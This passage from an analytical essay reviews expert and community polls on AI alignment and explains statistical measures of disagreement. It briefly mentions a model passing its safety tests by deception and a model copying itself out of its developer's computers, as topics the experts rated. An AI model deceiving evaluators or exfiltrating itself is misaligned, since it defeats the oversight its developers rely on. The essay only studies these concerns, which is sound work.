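In the comments, one member thought a worldwide agreement to avoid AGI would be very difficult, but that Western companies could feasibly cooperate and that this might buy enough time. On inner properties, some thought interpretability could solve the problem, while others thought the tools or the underlying concepts were still inadequate. Someone rejected the argument about checking outputs on the grounds that verifying a good plan is easier than producing one.

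From these disputes the team drew up a list of cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's position on the larger dispute:

- How powerful does a system or plan need to be to save the world?
- Is global cooperation so difficult that it would need powerful new technology from an AGI?
- Will developers know how capable their models are?
- Will capabilities increase smoothly?
- Will AI become useful for alignment or cooperation before it becomes good at deception?
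- Does training tend to produce consequentialist systems, and how hard are the extreme ones to avoid?
- How much extra does an aligned AGI cost compared with an unaligned one?

In a later comment, apparently from around the end of 2023, the poll's organiser expected the pattern of agreement to have held or shifted somewhat towards disagreement, but had not repeated the poll. Progress in AI governance had made the organiser more hopeful about cooperation. In the organiser's view, deception also seemed to be lagging a little behind usefulness for alignment, and language models were surprisingly non-consequentialist for their ability. The organiser had hoped that other groups would answer the same questions, but knew of none that had.

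One argument that the team agreed on in 2022 has since been disputed. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an April 2026 post, the LessWrong user lc contends that capabilities have not spread from wanted to unwanted tasks as readily as Yudkowsky said. Companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills such as software development, and lc says that a model improves much faster at the trained skill than at anything else. Habryka, a commenter, replied that a model trained to be a good software engineer also becomes a good lawyer, and that nobody can push a model far ahead in one field without improving it in the rest. Another commenter leaned towards lc's view, having seen recent training methods generalise less than they might have. lc suspected that the companies had measured how much training in one skill improves others, in which case their staff could settle much of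 the argument by giving the figure.

The crux about smooth progress is also still open. lc notes that sudden jumps in ability have not happened, although AI systems already do much of the work of AI research. A commenter answered that smooth progress may not be reassuring, because a slight gain in ability could make a model the first to pass its safety tests by deception. Danger could therefore rise suddenly even if ability rose steadily.

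### What companies and funders should do

Researchers agreed much more when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked about precautions. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts at companies trying to build AGI, at universities and in civil society to rate 50 statements about what those companies should do. The 51 who replied used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

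The mean across all statements was 1.39. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Support was strongest for assessing risks before deployment, testing models for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, restricting how people can use powerful models, and having outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. For each of these, the mean was at least 1.76 and 98% of respondents agreed.

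The wording of the statements made them fairly easy to agree with. One was that companies should set "appropriate safety restrictions", and another was that they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". An expert who would pause at the first sign of danger and one who would wait for proof of imminent disaster could both strongly agree with the second. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the practical details still need much work.

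Support was weaker for practices that would require a company to share information or access with outsiders, or to hold back its products. The five lowest mean scores, all still positive, were for notifying other companies before a deployment, refraining from deploying models much more capable than any that exist, letting rival companies' researchers scrutinise models, warning people whom a model will harm, and notifying the government. Refraining from deploying much more capable models met the most opposition, from 16.2% of respondents. Mean support was higher among company staff (1.54) than among academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36), though the staff who answered may have been those most sympathetic to safety work.

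Most AI experts outside the safety field also agree with a broad statement of concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many were unfamiliar with specific ideas from AI safety. The respondents' wider views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't.

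In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which technical work deserves funding. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 people, most of whom had written relevant papers, to rate the research areas they knew well from a list of 105. The 53 who took part rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

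O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying each area's two average ratings. Predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, but only three or four people rated it. The ranking is more reliable for monitoring AI agents, which came fourth with nine raters, and for detecting hidden abilities, which had 16 raters and scored above 4 out of 5 on both questions. Six of the top ten areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. All but one of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and ready for progress.

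Some areas seemed important but too hard for that budget. Respondents rated controlling access to AI systems 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for the likely benefit of the money. They rated preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers 4.00 and 2.75. Only four people rated each of these areas, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own subjects.

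### Digital minds

CaML names *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) as a model for more rigorous work on the kinds of question CaML asked. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They gave all respondents the same definition of a digital mind and told them to consider only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed.

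The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that someone will ever create one at 73%. The median probability of their creation was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably oversampled people who consider digital minds likely or important. But they cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the year by which the chance reaches 50% was also 2050. The selection of experts may therefore not have affected that estimate much.

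Respondents also predicted their own expert group's median answer on the chance of digital minds by 2040. The AI research and policy experts predicted 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. Digital minds researchers predicted 42% and had a median of 50.5%, a gap that could be due to chance. The philosophers and other academics predicted 33.2%, close to their median of 35%, while the seven forecasters predicted 30.4% and had a median of 15%. Caviola and Saad suggest that people may hesitate to tell colleagues that they expect digital minds soon, which would make the opinion seem rarer than it is. Respondents may also have been thinking of their whole profession, forgetting that enthusiasts were more likely to take the survey.

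Respondents mildly favoured a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, leaving aside whether it could work. Their average rating was 5.1 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only eight of 65 thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that computing power would accumulate during the ban, so that digital minds would arrive suddenly and in large numbers once it ended.

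Caviola and Saad also asked whether efforts to make AI safe will mostly conflict with or support efforts to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, a question close to CaML's statement on model wellbeing and alignment. The mean answer was 4.3 on a seven-point scale from conflict to synergy. Some respondents expected interpretability tools to help with both aims, while others worried that monitoring or shutting down a sentient system would harm it. Caviola and Saad report little convergence, but the standard deviation was only 1.3, so most answers were fairly close to the midpoint, which meant neutral or uncertain. Respondents therefore seem to have been more unsure than divided into two opposed camps.

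### Where researchers agree

These polls suggest that researchers largely agree that alignment faces serious problems and that certain precautions are sensible. They disagree more about how likely failure is and which approach will prevent it. CaML's July results partly fit this pattern, since voters nearly all agreed that an AI's traits should include compassion but were divided on where to spend the next dollar.

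Part of this contrast may come from the question format. A five-point scale groups together everyone who strongly agrees, while a probability question separates someone who says 20% from someone who says 60%. The choice of statements also matters, since CaML looked for controversies while GovAI listed practices that many safety-minded people would find reasonable.

*Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, a 2023 LessWrong thread meant to find subjects for debate, let anyone add a claim, vote on the others and mark those they wanted to read about. The claims included that good alignment researchers should more often work at the big AI companies, that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to leave humanity alive, and that research on the theory of agents should become more academic. One participant complained that early statements had an advantage because more people saw them, and that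 it was hard not to be influenced by the visible votes. A thread like this can bring up disputes that an organiser would have missed, but it will contain few claims that everybody accepts, because nobody has a reason to add them.

The DeepMind poll is a better test because the same eight people rated all 43 arguments. The nine claims they most agreed were true are all about what AI will be able to do or why it is hard to align and contain. Many of the sixteen arguments that divided them concern possible solutions, such as cooperation, narrow AI and outputs that people can check. Others concern the problem itself, such as whether dangerous abilities will arrive quickly and whether the worst problems will stay hidden until then.

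O'Brien and colleagues also used one scale throughout, although different people rated each area. The five areas with the least variance (the square of the standard deviation) all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. Averaged over the two ratings, the variance was 0.29 for detecting hidden abilities and 2.80, the largest, for building AI architectures that are robust and whose behaviour developers can verify. An even spread over the five points would give 2, so the 12 people who rated that area tended towards opposite ends of the scale on whether the approach would reduce serious harm and whether money would advance it.

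The areas where respondents agreed mostly had high ratings, and high average ratings leave less room for opinions to spread. This explains only part of the difference in agreement between areas. Detecting hidden abilities had an average importance of 4.38, which would allow a variance of about 2 if everyone answered either 1 or 5, but the actual variance was 0.38.

The same contrast appears within interpretability. Respondents agreed closely on the value of validating and applying interpretability methods (average variance 0.44). They disagreed sharply about feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what particular parts of a network do (average variance 2.56). Only six to eight people answered each question, so replacing a few of them could have changed these results. Still, it is plausible that people who doubt a method will support checking whether it works.

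Security doesn't fit the pattern neatly. In GovAI's survey, experts generally supported protecting AI companies against spies and thieves, but O'Brien and colleagues found that data centre security was among the areas with the most disagreement, with an average variance of 2.21. The questions were different, though, and an expert can want a company to guard its data centres while doubting that research on the subject would prevent many deaths or that $10 million would make much difference to it.

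Precautions attract wide support partly because they make sense at very different levels of risk. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% can both want companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, since testing is a small burden compared with a catastrophe. They would probably disagree about a precaution that meant giving up a valuable product for several years. Most of GovAI's statements didn't mention such tradeoffs, so respondents did not have to say how much they would give up for safety.

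## How is disagreement turned into a number?

Organisers usually summarise the answers to a statement in one or two figures, and their choice of figures can make a group look united or divided. CaML reports the mean and the standard deviation, sometimes with the share of voters who agreed. On CaML's scale from −5 to +5, the mean is 0 if everyone answers 0, but also if half answer −5 and half answer +5.

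The share above neutral is the proportion of respondents who chose any positive number. It is easy to understand, but it counts +1 and +5 the same, and it doesn't show whether the other respondents disagreed or chose 0.

The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. On this scale it ranges from 0, if everyone gives the same answer, to 5, if half the group is at each end. Because the distances are squared, a few answers far from the mean can raise the SD a good deal.

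A more direct measure of conflict is the chance that two respondents picked at random fall on opposite sides of neutral. It equals 2 × (share who agree) × (share who disagree), with the 2 included because either person could be the one who agrees. Its maximum is 50%, when half the group agrees and half disagrees. In CaML's vote on compassion, 89% agreed, so at most 11% disagreed and the chance was at most 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20% (own calculation). For the statement that s-risk research is on track, with which 3 of 73 voters agreed, it was at most 8%. These are upper limits because some voters who didn't agree may have chosen 0.

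### Three groups with nearly the same SD

The table compares three invented groups (own calculations).

| | Answers spread evenly over all 11 points | 60% at 0, 20% at each end | Half at −3, half at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share above neutral | 45% | 20% | 50% |
| SD | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| Chance of opposition | 41% | 8% | 50% |

In the evenly spread group, the squared distances from the mean add up to 110 over the 11 points, so their average is 10 and the SD is √10, or 3.16. In the mostly neutral group, 40% of the answers have a squared distance of 25 and the rest have 0, so the average is again 10. In the group with two camps, every answer is exactly 3 points from the mean, so the SD is 3.

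A standard deviation (SD) near 3.1 can come from opinions spread evenly across the scale, from a largely neutral group with a few enthusiasts at each end, or from two opposed camps. The public's SD of 3.1 on whether AI safety neglects non-human suffering therefore doesn't by itself confirm the two opposing camps that CaML describes. The histogram of the votes is the right evidence, though small dips in its middle mean little. If about 96 people voted and opinion was spread evenly, each of the 11 points would get about nine votes, and that number would typically vary by about three in either direction by chance.

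The SD can fall even as camps form. Suppose half of a group is at −3, a quarter at +1 and a quarter at +5, which gives an SD of 3.3. If everyone on the positive side then moves to +3, the group has two camps instead of one, but the SD drops to 3.0. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) makes the general point that variance always falls when people gather at the average of their former positions, so it is a poor measure of division into two camps.

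### An index for ordered scales

In 2001 Cees van der Eijk proposed a coefficient of agreement, A, for ordered rating scales. It equals +1 if everyone chooses the same point, 0 if the answers are spread evenly, and −1 if half of them are at each end.

A is calculated by cutting the histogram into horizontal layers. The bottom layer is as tall as the shortest bar that isn't empty, and it covers every point that anyone chose. After this layer is removed, the next is cut from what remains in the same way, until no answers are left. Within each layer, all the bars have the same height, so only the pattern of filled and empty points matters. *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin, 2023) gives an example in which 1,000 answers on a seven-point scale divide into seven layers and give an A of 0.61.

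The score of each layer is:

U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

Here K is the number of points on the scale and S is the number of filled points in the layer. The part in brackets is 1 if the layer covers a single point and 0 if it covers the whole scale. U is 1 if the filled points are next to each other, and lower if there are gaps between them:

U = ((K − 2) × TU − (K − 1) × TDU) / ((K − 2) × (TU + TDU))

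TU and TDU are counts of triples, which are sets of three points taken in order along the scale. The counting rule in *User-written Stata Program* (Ecker, 2010) uses only triples with exactly two filled points. If the empty point is in the middle, the triple has a gap that a single peak would not have, and it adds one to TDU. If the empty point is at either end, the triple is consistent with a single peak and adds one to TU. A is the average of the layers' scores, weighted by each layer's share of the answers.

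For the mostly neutral group, the bottom layer has 20% of the answers at each of −5, 0 and +5. Sixteen triples have their empty point in the middle and eight have it at an end, so U is (9 × 8 − 10 × 16)/(9 × 24), or −0.41. Multiplying by 0.8, the value of the part in brackets, gives this layer a score of −0.33. The layer holds 60% of the answers, and the other 40% are all at 0 and score 1, so A is 0.6 × (−0.33) + 0.4 × 1, or +0.20. A is 0 for the evenly spread group and −0.16 for the two camps at −3 and +3 (own calculations), so it separates three groups whose SDs are nearly the same.

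A also depends on how far apart the camps are. Two equal camps at −2 and +2 would have an A of +0.27, which is on the agreement side of zero, even though half of all random pairs would still be on opposite sides. Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues found the same tendency in artificial data in *Quantifying Polarization* (2025), where A did not register two visible peaks until they were further apart. They consider this an advantage or a drawback depending on whether polarisation is meant to include distance. For an alignment poll it is probably an advantage, since researchers who give a claim 30% and 70% may have less to argue about than researchers who give it 0% and 100%.

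The value of A doesn't show where on the scale people agree. It would be the same whether nearly everyone was at −4 or at +4. Ruedin therefore recommends reporting a central value alongside A, such as a type of median.

### Choosing among measures

Nobody has established which measure is best, but measures can be tested against the judgement of specialists. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, used ratings of 15 invented histograms by 60 polarisation researchers. They compared the researchers' ranking with each measure's ranking using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The measure A scored 0.67, so it ordered about five pairs in six as the specialists did.

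A simpler measure, the average distance of answers from the median, scored 0.77. Two measures that give large blocs extra weight scored highest, at about 0.89. One is Aranda and colleagues' own MEC, the least effort needed to move everyone to a single position, with each bloc's size squared and the distance it moves raised to the power of 1.15. But they had searched for the exponents that best fitted these same 15 histograms, so MEC might do worse on new ones.

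For the three invented groups, MEC is 56% of its maximum for the two camps, 16% for the mostly neutral group and 9% for the evenly spread one (own calculations). Both A and MEC rate the two camps as the most polarised, but A puts the evenly spread group second because it counts the other group's many neutral answers as agreement. MEC puts the evenly spread group last because no point on the scale holds more than an eleventh of its answers, so it has no large bloc. Readers who care about organised factions may prefer MEC, while those who want to know how much common ground exists may prefer A.

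The choice of measure can change the result substantially. Di Martino and colleagues applied five measures to the political leanings of the people who commented on 117,457 YouTube videos. On the bimodality coefficient, which combines a distribution's asymmetry with the weight of its tails, 78% of the comment sections exceeded the usual threshold for having more than one peak. On Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from the nearest single-peaked shape, only 3% showed a statistically significant departure. The coefficient often wrongly indicates more than one peak when a distribution has a single peak but is lopsided, as answers to a popular statement usually are.

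Di Martino and colleagues conclude that no measure is best for every purpose, and they consider plotting the data and counting the peaks useful when the data set is small enough. With 15 statements, an organiser can easily publish a histogram for each one so that readers can check any index reported with it.

### How precise is a panel of 14?

CaML published no margins of error. We calculated the intervals in this part from its rounded figures, assuming that respondents were a random sample of a larger population. If many such samples were drawn and a 95% confidence interval calculated from each, 95% of those intervals would include the population's true mean.

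The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary from one sample to another, and equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of respondents. On the statement that s-risk work matters more than x-risk work at the margin, the 14 panellists had a mean of +1.2 and an SD of 3.2, so the standard error is 3.2/√14, or about 0.86. Multiplying this by 2.16, the factor for a sample of 14, gives a margin of about 1.8 and an interval from about −0.6 to +3.0. If the answers are read as probabilities, the population's average could be from 44% to 80%, so the panel's result is compatible with a population that leans slightly against the statement.

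The SD of a small panel is uncertain too. If opinion were spread evenly over the scale, the SDs of random groups of 14 would typically differ from the true value by about 0.4. Chance could easily explain the difference between the panel's SDs of 3.2 on this question and 2.6 on interpretability.

The public is a larger group, so its mean is more precise. CaML doesn't report how many people voted on this statement, but the average across all 15 statements was about 96, and no public SD exceeded 3.1, so the standard error is at most about 0.32. The standard error of the 2.4-point gap between panel and public is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 0.91. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about +0.5 to +4.3. Almost 90% of the squared error comes from the panel, so a thousand more public votes would hardly narrow the interval.

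That interval excludes zero, but its calculation assumes that CaML chose this statement in advance. CaML compared panel and public on 14 statements and highlighted the largest difference. Each observed gap is the real gap plus random error, and in the largest of 14, the error probably widened the gap. If CaML repeated both polls with new random samples, the gap on this statement would probably be smaller.

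When there are 14 gaps to choose from, the largest can be sizeable by chance alone. Suppose that the panel and the public came from populations with identical views on every statement, and that each gap was independent and as uncertain as this one. The largest gap would then exceed 1.9 points about half the time and reach 2.4 points about one time in five. A standard correction for 14 comparisons widens the interval to about −0.7 to +5.5, which includes zero. These figures are rough because the same people answered all the statements and some of the other gaps were less uncertain.

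The full correction may be too strict here. Anyone who knew the panellists' interests could have predicted that they would favour s-risk work more than the public does, and a gap predicted in advance doesn't need to be corrected for being picked out afterwards. So it is fairly likely that the two groups differ on this question, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Neither group was a random sample, and an interval can't correct for how CaML chose the panellists. A reader who only wants to know what these 14 people thought doesn't need an interval, since their mean was +1.2.

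### Finding camps across several statements

All these measures deal with one statement at a time, but a camp is usually a group of people who agree with one another on many things. Suppose 100 people vote on whether s-risk work deserves priority and on whether AI safety neglects non-human suffering, and each statement splits them 50 to 50. If the same 50 people accept both statements, there are two camps. If 25 accept both, 25 reject both and 50 accept only one, knowing a person's answer to one statement doesn't help predict their answer to the other. The means, SDs and histograms could be identical in both cases.

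To tell the cases apart, an organiser needs a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each statement. The table can omit names as long as it keeps each person's answers together. Polis, an online tool in which participants vote on short statements and can add their own, is built around such a table. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes the table as a space with one dimension for each statement, in which people who vote alike are close together.

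Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce the 15 dimensions to two, so that the results can be drawn. The first component is a weighted sum of a person's answers, with the weights chosen so that people's totals differ as much as possible. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first. If the same people accept both statements in the example above, the first component is in effect a single score that places the two camps at opposite ends.

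Polis then groups people with a method called k-means. The method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number with the highest silhouette score, which is high when people are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

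Polis can also use these groups to find statements that every group is likely to approve, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls group informed consensus. For alignment researchers, a list of these statements could be more useful than overall averages, because a statement that a large camp strongly supports can have a high average even if a small camp rejects it.

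vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public consultation, used Polis in a deliberation on AI regulation, and its report identified five opinion groups. Five is also the most that Polis looks for, so there might have been more. The minimum is a weakness as well, since a method that never considers a single group will divide even people who largely agree. Closer to alignment research, a LessWrong user set up a Polis poll on AGI and x-risk for the site's readers and announced it in *LessWrong Poll on AGI*. The user asked voters to come back as others added statements, since those who voted early would not have seen the later ones.

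Organisers commonly estimate these missing votes from the pattern of votes that people did cast, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* describes, so some positions on the map are partly guesses. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* questions whether a standard clustering formula suits public deliberation, and suggests looking for groups that represent the participants' attitudes fairly. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, cites a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory (the study of how to combine individual preferences) than by Polis's summary.

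CaML's report treats each statement separately, so readers can't tell whether the voters who thought AI safety neglects non-human suffering also favoured s-risk work. The public votes might allow comparisons across statements if CaML linked each voter's answers, though the differing vote totals suggest that many voters skipped some statements. The panel of 14 people is too small for this kind of analysis. K-means would still sort them into groups based on their answers to the 14 statements, but one or two unusual respondents could determine the groupings.

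An organiser can test whether clusters could be due to chance by shuffling the answers to each statement among the respondents. This breaks any link between a person's answers to different statements but leaves the overall distribution of answers to each statement unchanged. If the shuffled data produce groups that look just as distinct, the original clusters are not evidence of camps.

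## Do people who answer differently understand the question differently?

Every measure of spread relies on respondents having answered the same question. If they didn't, part of the spread may come from a verbal dispute, an apparent disagreement that disappears once the parties define their terms. In a famous example from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People who agree about every movement can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because "go round" could mean passing to its north, east, south and west, which he does, or getting behind its back, which he doesn't.

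In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is just verbal. The parties stop using the contested word and try to restate their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence that they understand in the same way but still disagree about, and that disagreement was part of the original argument, then the dispute was not just verbal. If they find no such sentence, it probably was. But some words may be too basic to replace. Two people who disagree about whether we *ought* to help shrimps may find no simpler way to put it, even though their disagreement is not just verbal.

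CaML's voters may have judged whether AI safety "neglects" non-human suffering by the size of the problem or by how seriously most people take it. If two voters on opposite sides had to state their views without the word "neglects", both might accept that AI safety researchers spend little of their time on non-human suffering but still take it more seriously than most people do. If both also accept that researchers should spend more time on it, they disagreed only about what "neglects" means. If only one accepts this, they disagree about priorities.

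Respondents' reasons suggest that their answers differ partly because they understand the question differently and partly because they disagree about the subject. Both sides could accept one panellist's point that the subject gets more attention in AI safety than elsewhere, but many would still reject that panellist's view that the subject hardly matters unless alignment works in general.

### Undefined terms

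Vasco Grilo commented under CaML's polls that he wanted to take part in the July round but didn't know how to answer. The statement about animals concerned the world after AGI, but AGI already exists on some definitions and may never exist on others. He also didn't know what counted as suffering. Moving away from something harmful might be enough, or the animal might need some awareness of its own mental states. Defining suffering as a bad feeling wouldn't help him, because he doubts that conscious experience in that sense exists. He said his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions.

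Another July voter changed an answer "quite a lot" after learning from an organiser's comment what the question meant. In June, a voter called NickLaing felt he had to agree that partially aligned AIs are likely to be stable under reflection, because he thought the world was more likely to survive their arrival than to end. The statement was about whether the AIs would keep their values, but in the results his answer would look like any other vote in favour.

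Two respondents understood "alignment" itself differently. Pablo Ariño Fernández took it to mean that an AI serves the goals of its users and creators, so he completely rejected the statement that alignment to humans would avoid moral catastrophes to animals. Max Clarke thought it required an understanding of good and bad. If neither could use the word, they might agree that an AI that serves its users and creators would help people run factory farms, and that an AI that understands good and bad would not.

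Miles Tidmarsh explained under CaML's June polls that "robust alignment" was a deliberately vague term, meant to include each voter's view of how hard alignment is. This lets people with very different theories vote on the same statement, but two voters who expect the same results from a training method can vote differently because one has a stricter standard for calling an AI robustly aligned.

### Opposite reasons for the same vote

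Michael Dickens objected within hours to the June statement that robust alignment requires an intervention during pretraining, calling it the wrong question. He expected no current approach to work, and thought that any method that did work would look nothing like pretraining or post-training, the later phase in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. Jasmine Brazilek replied that CaML had deliberately left post-training out of the statement so that people who thought alignment needed a new paradigm would also count as disagreeing.

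A vote against the statement could therefore come from an optimist who thinks developers can align a model after pretraining or from a pessimist who thinks no existing method works. These two people would want very different research plans. A funder who read both votes as support for post-training would misread the pessimist's.

People who reject the terms of a statement are also counted with those who deny it. Clarke objected that "partially aligned" had no meaning in the statement about reflection, and Tidmarsh told him that the intended vote was 100% disagreement. Clarke's later explanation fit that vote, because he thought partial alignment would almost never last. But someone who finds the phrase meaningless has no view about whether partial alignment will last.

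Organisers can deal with this by listing the alternatives. On pretraining, voters could choose from four answers: alignment needs an intervention during pretraining, post-training is enough, neither is enough without a new approach, or the question rests on a mistake.

### Probabilities and values

In July, CaML told voters to treat their percentage of agreement as a probability. The same reading applied to the June scale, but CaML explained this only after voters asked. When PipFoweraker objected that "will" is not "could", Tidmarsh answered that 100% agreement meant "definitely true" and 30% disagreement meant "probably not".

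That reply suggests that some voters could have chosen the wrong answer. The June scale had percentages on both sides of neutral. If the July scale did too, a voter who gave a statement a 30% chance and followed the instruction literally would have chosen "30% agree", which is on the wrong side of neutral. The correct choice would have been "40% disagree", or −2 on the scale from −5 to +5 (own calculation). Most voters probably worked this out, but CaML has no way to check.

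A scale of probabilities also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Dawn Drescher wanted to go beyond the maximum vote on whether multipolar worlds will compete away over 90% of the value. Drescher's reason was that such worlds make astronomical suffering more likely, which would be far worse than losing the value. But Drescher also thought "will" was too strong for something that only might happen. Tidmarsh conceded that s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) "break the scale".

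The difficulty is greater when a statement is about what people should do. Suppose one voter is 95% sure that the next dollar would do slightly more good in s-risk work than in x-risk work, and another is only 60% sure but thinks it could do a hundred times as much good. Under CaML's instructions, the first should vote +4.5 and the second +1, although the second may have far more reason to move the money. A vote of +2 for compassion as a trait of AI might come from someone who is 70% sure it belongs on the list, or from someone who is certain it does but ranks it below honesty. A voter who thinks moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false has no probability to report.

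### The middle of the scale

A vote near the middle can mean several things besides even odds or no opinion, as the comments under CaML's June polls show. JulieGreen didn't know enough to agree or disagree about multipolar worlds. Zoe L predicted fierce competition in the short term and cooperation or a dominant winner in the long term, and averaged the two to slightly disagree with the same statement. Clarke said he neither agreed nor disagreed about pretraining, because robust alignment should work with or without it. Tidmarsh suggested that this amounted to strong disagreement, since alignment that works without pretraining doesn't require it, but Clarke still would not say that pretraining was unnecessary.

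The DeepMind researchers who rated the "AGI Ruin" arguments had "unclear" as their middle option and used it to mean different things. One of them chose it for the argument that fast gains in ability are likely and would break several safety measures at once. This person thought fast gains unlikely but agreed that they would break the measures. They had a definite opinion on each half of the argument, but the rating looks like indecision. For another argument, "unclear" meant that the answer depended on the definitions.

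A "no opinion" option would let people who know too little skip the question, and a separate confidence rating would distinguish a well-researched answer of 50% from a guess. Neither helps when a statement makes two claims at once, so the organiser has to split it.

### Accepting a claim but not its implications

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports that team members often accepted an argument as stated but disliked the conclusion it seemed to support. They disagreed about how much the argument added to the risk, and many of them then chose "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". One member called it "misleadingly true" that some problems may first appear in dangerous situations, because researchers can create similar problems earlier and study them safely. Another agreed that discovering a model's plan to kill people wouldn't by itself let developers build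 a stronger model without such a plan, but thought the discovery would transform the debate about AI risk.

Some members had also rated Yudkowsky's original arguments and others the team's short summaries, so they were not always judging the same text.

The team concluded that it should have collected two scores, one for agreement with the statement and one for agreement with its implications for risk. This would have distinguished members who doubt an argument from those who accept it but think it matters little for risk. The second score needs a clearer definition, though, because respondents would have to guess which implications the organiser had in mind. It would be clearer to ask for the probability of a catastrophe if the statement is true, and again if it is false. Someone who answers 30% and 28% thinks the statement's truth makes little difference to the risk. Asking for two scores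 would have doubled the number of ratings from 43 to 86, so an organiser with limited time might do this only for statements on which opinions are split.

### How precise should a question be?

Grilo wanted every question to be precise enough for the forecasting site Metaculus. For the statement that benchmarks will become useless, he wanted to know what share of benchmarks it covered, when this would happen, and how useless they had to be. People might answer differently for 90% of benchmarks than for 99.9%. He accepted that CaML's method might suit its audience, and that repeating the polls could give some impression of what panellists think. But he would put very little weight on the results, partly because he doesn't trust forecasts made in a few minutes on such hard questions.

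One of the organisers replied that they would think about how much detail to include in future, but expected that more clarification would make the questions less accessible. Another commenter hoped that voters' written reasons would help, since they probably show how each person understood the question.

Grilo is right about how much weight the averages deserve. If one careful reader's answer can move from one end of the scale to the other depending on the definition, the average combines voters' beliefs with their guesses about what CaML meant. More votes would not remove that problem. But the Metaculus standard is too strict for many of these statements, because no event will ever settle whether compassion should be among an AI's traits or how much a shrimp matters. An organiser could replace animal suffering with something countable, such as the number of animals on farms, but that question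 would be of little interest to a respondent who cares about wild animals.

The organisers' worry about participation is reasonable too. CaML promised that 15 statements would take less than five minutes. At ordinary reading speed, a 40-word definition takes about ten seconds to read, so adding one to every statement would add around two and a half minutes (own calculation). Some people would give up, and nobody has measured how many. An organiser could find out by showing the definitions to a random half of the voters.

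Organisers can make a poll much more precise without asking more of voters by testing the wording before it opens. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, says in its *FAQ* that it had test respondents take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they arrived at their answers. Half a dozen such sessions would probably have revealed the problems with "partially aligned" and "post-AGI".

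### Similar milestones, dates decades apart

Careful testing doesn't remove every effect of wording. AI Impacts asks some respondents when unaided AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others when labour will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The two milestones sound almost the same, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

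AI Impacts ran its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the 1,580 researchers in the analysis saw a 50% chance of automation by 2042 when asked about all tasks, and by 2098 when asked about all occupations. AI Impacts assigns researchers to questions at random, so the 56-year gap is very unlikely to be due to different kinds of people seeing each wording.

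The gap also appears in earlier editions, and AI Impacts remarked of the 2023 results that the two questions had got very different answers "as always". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2059 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation in the 2022 survey, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Respondents put full automation 3.8, 3.9 and 4.1 times as far from the survey year as high-level machine intelligence in 2022, 2023 and 2024 (own calculations). The ratio hardly changed even though both dates moved much closer.

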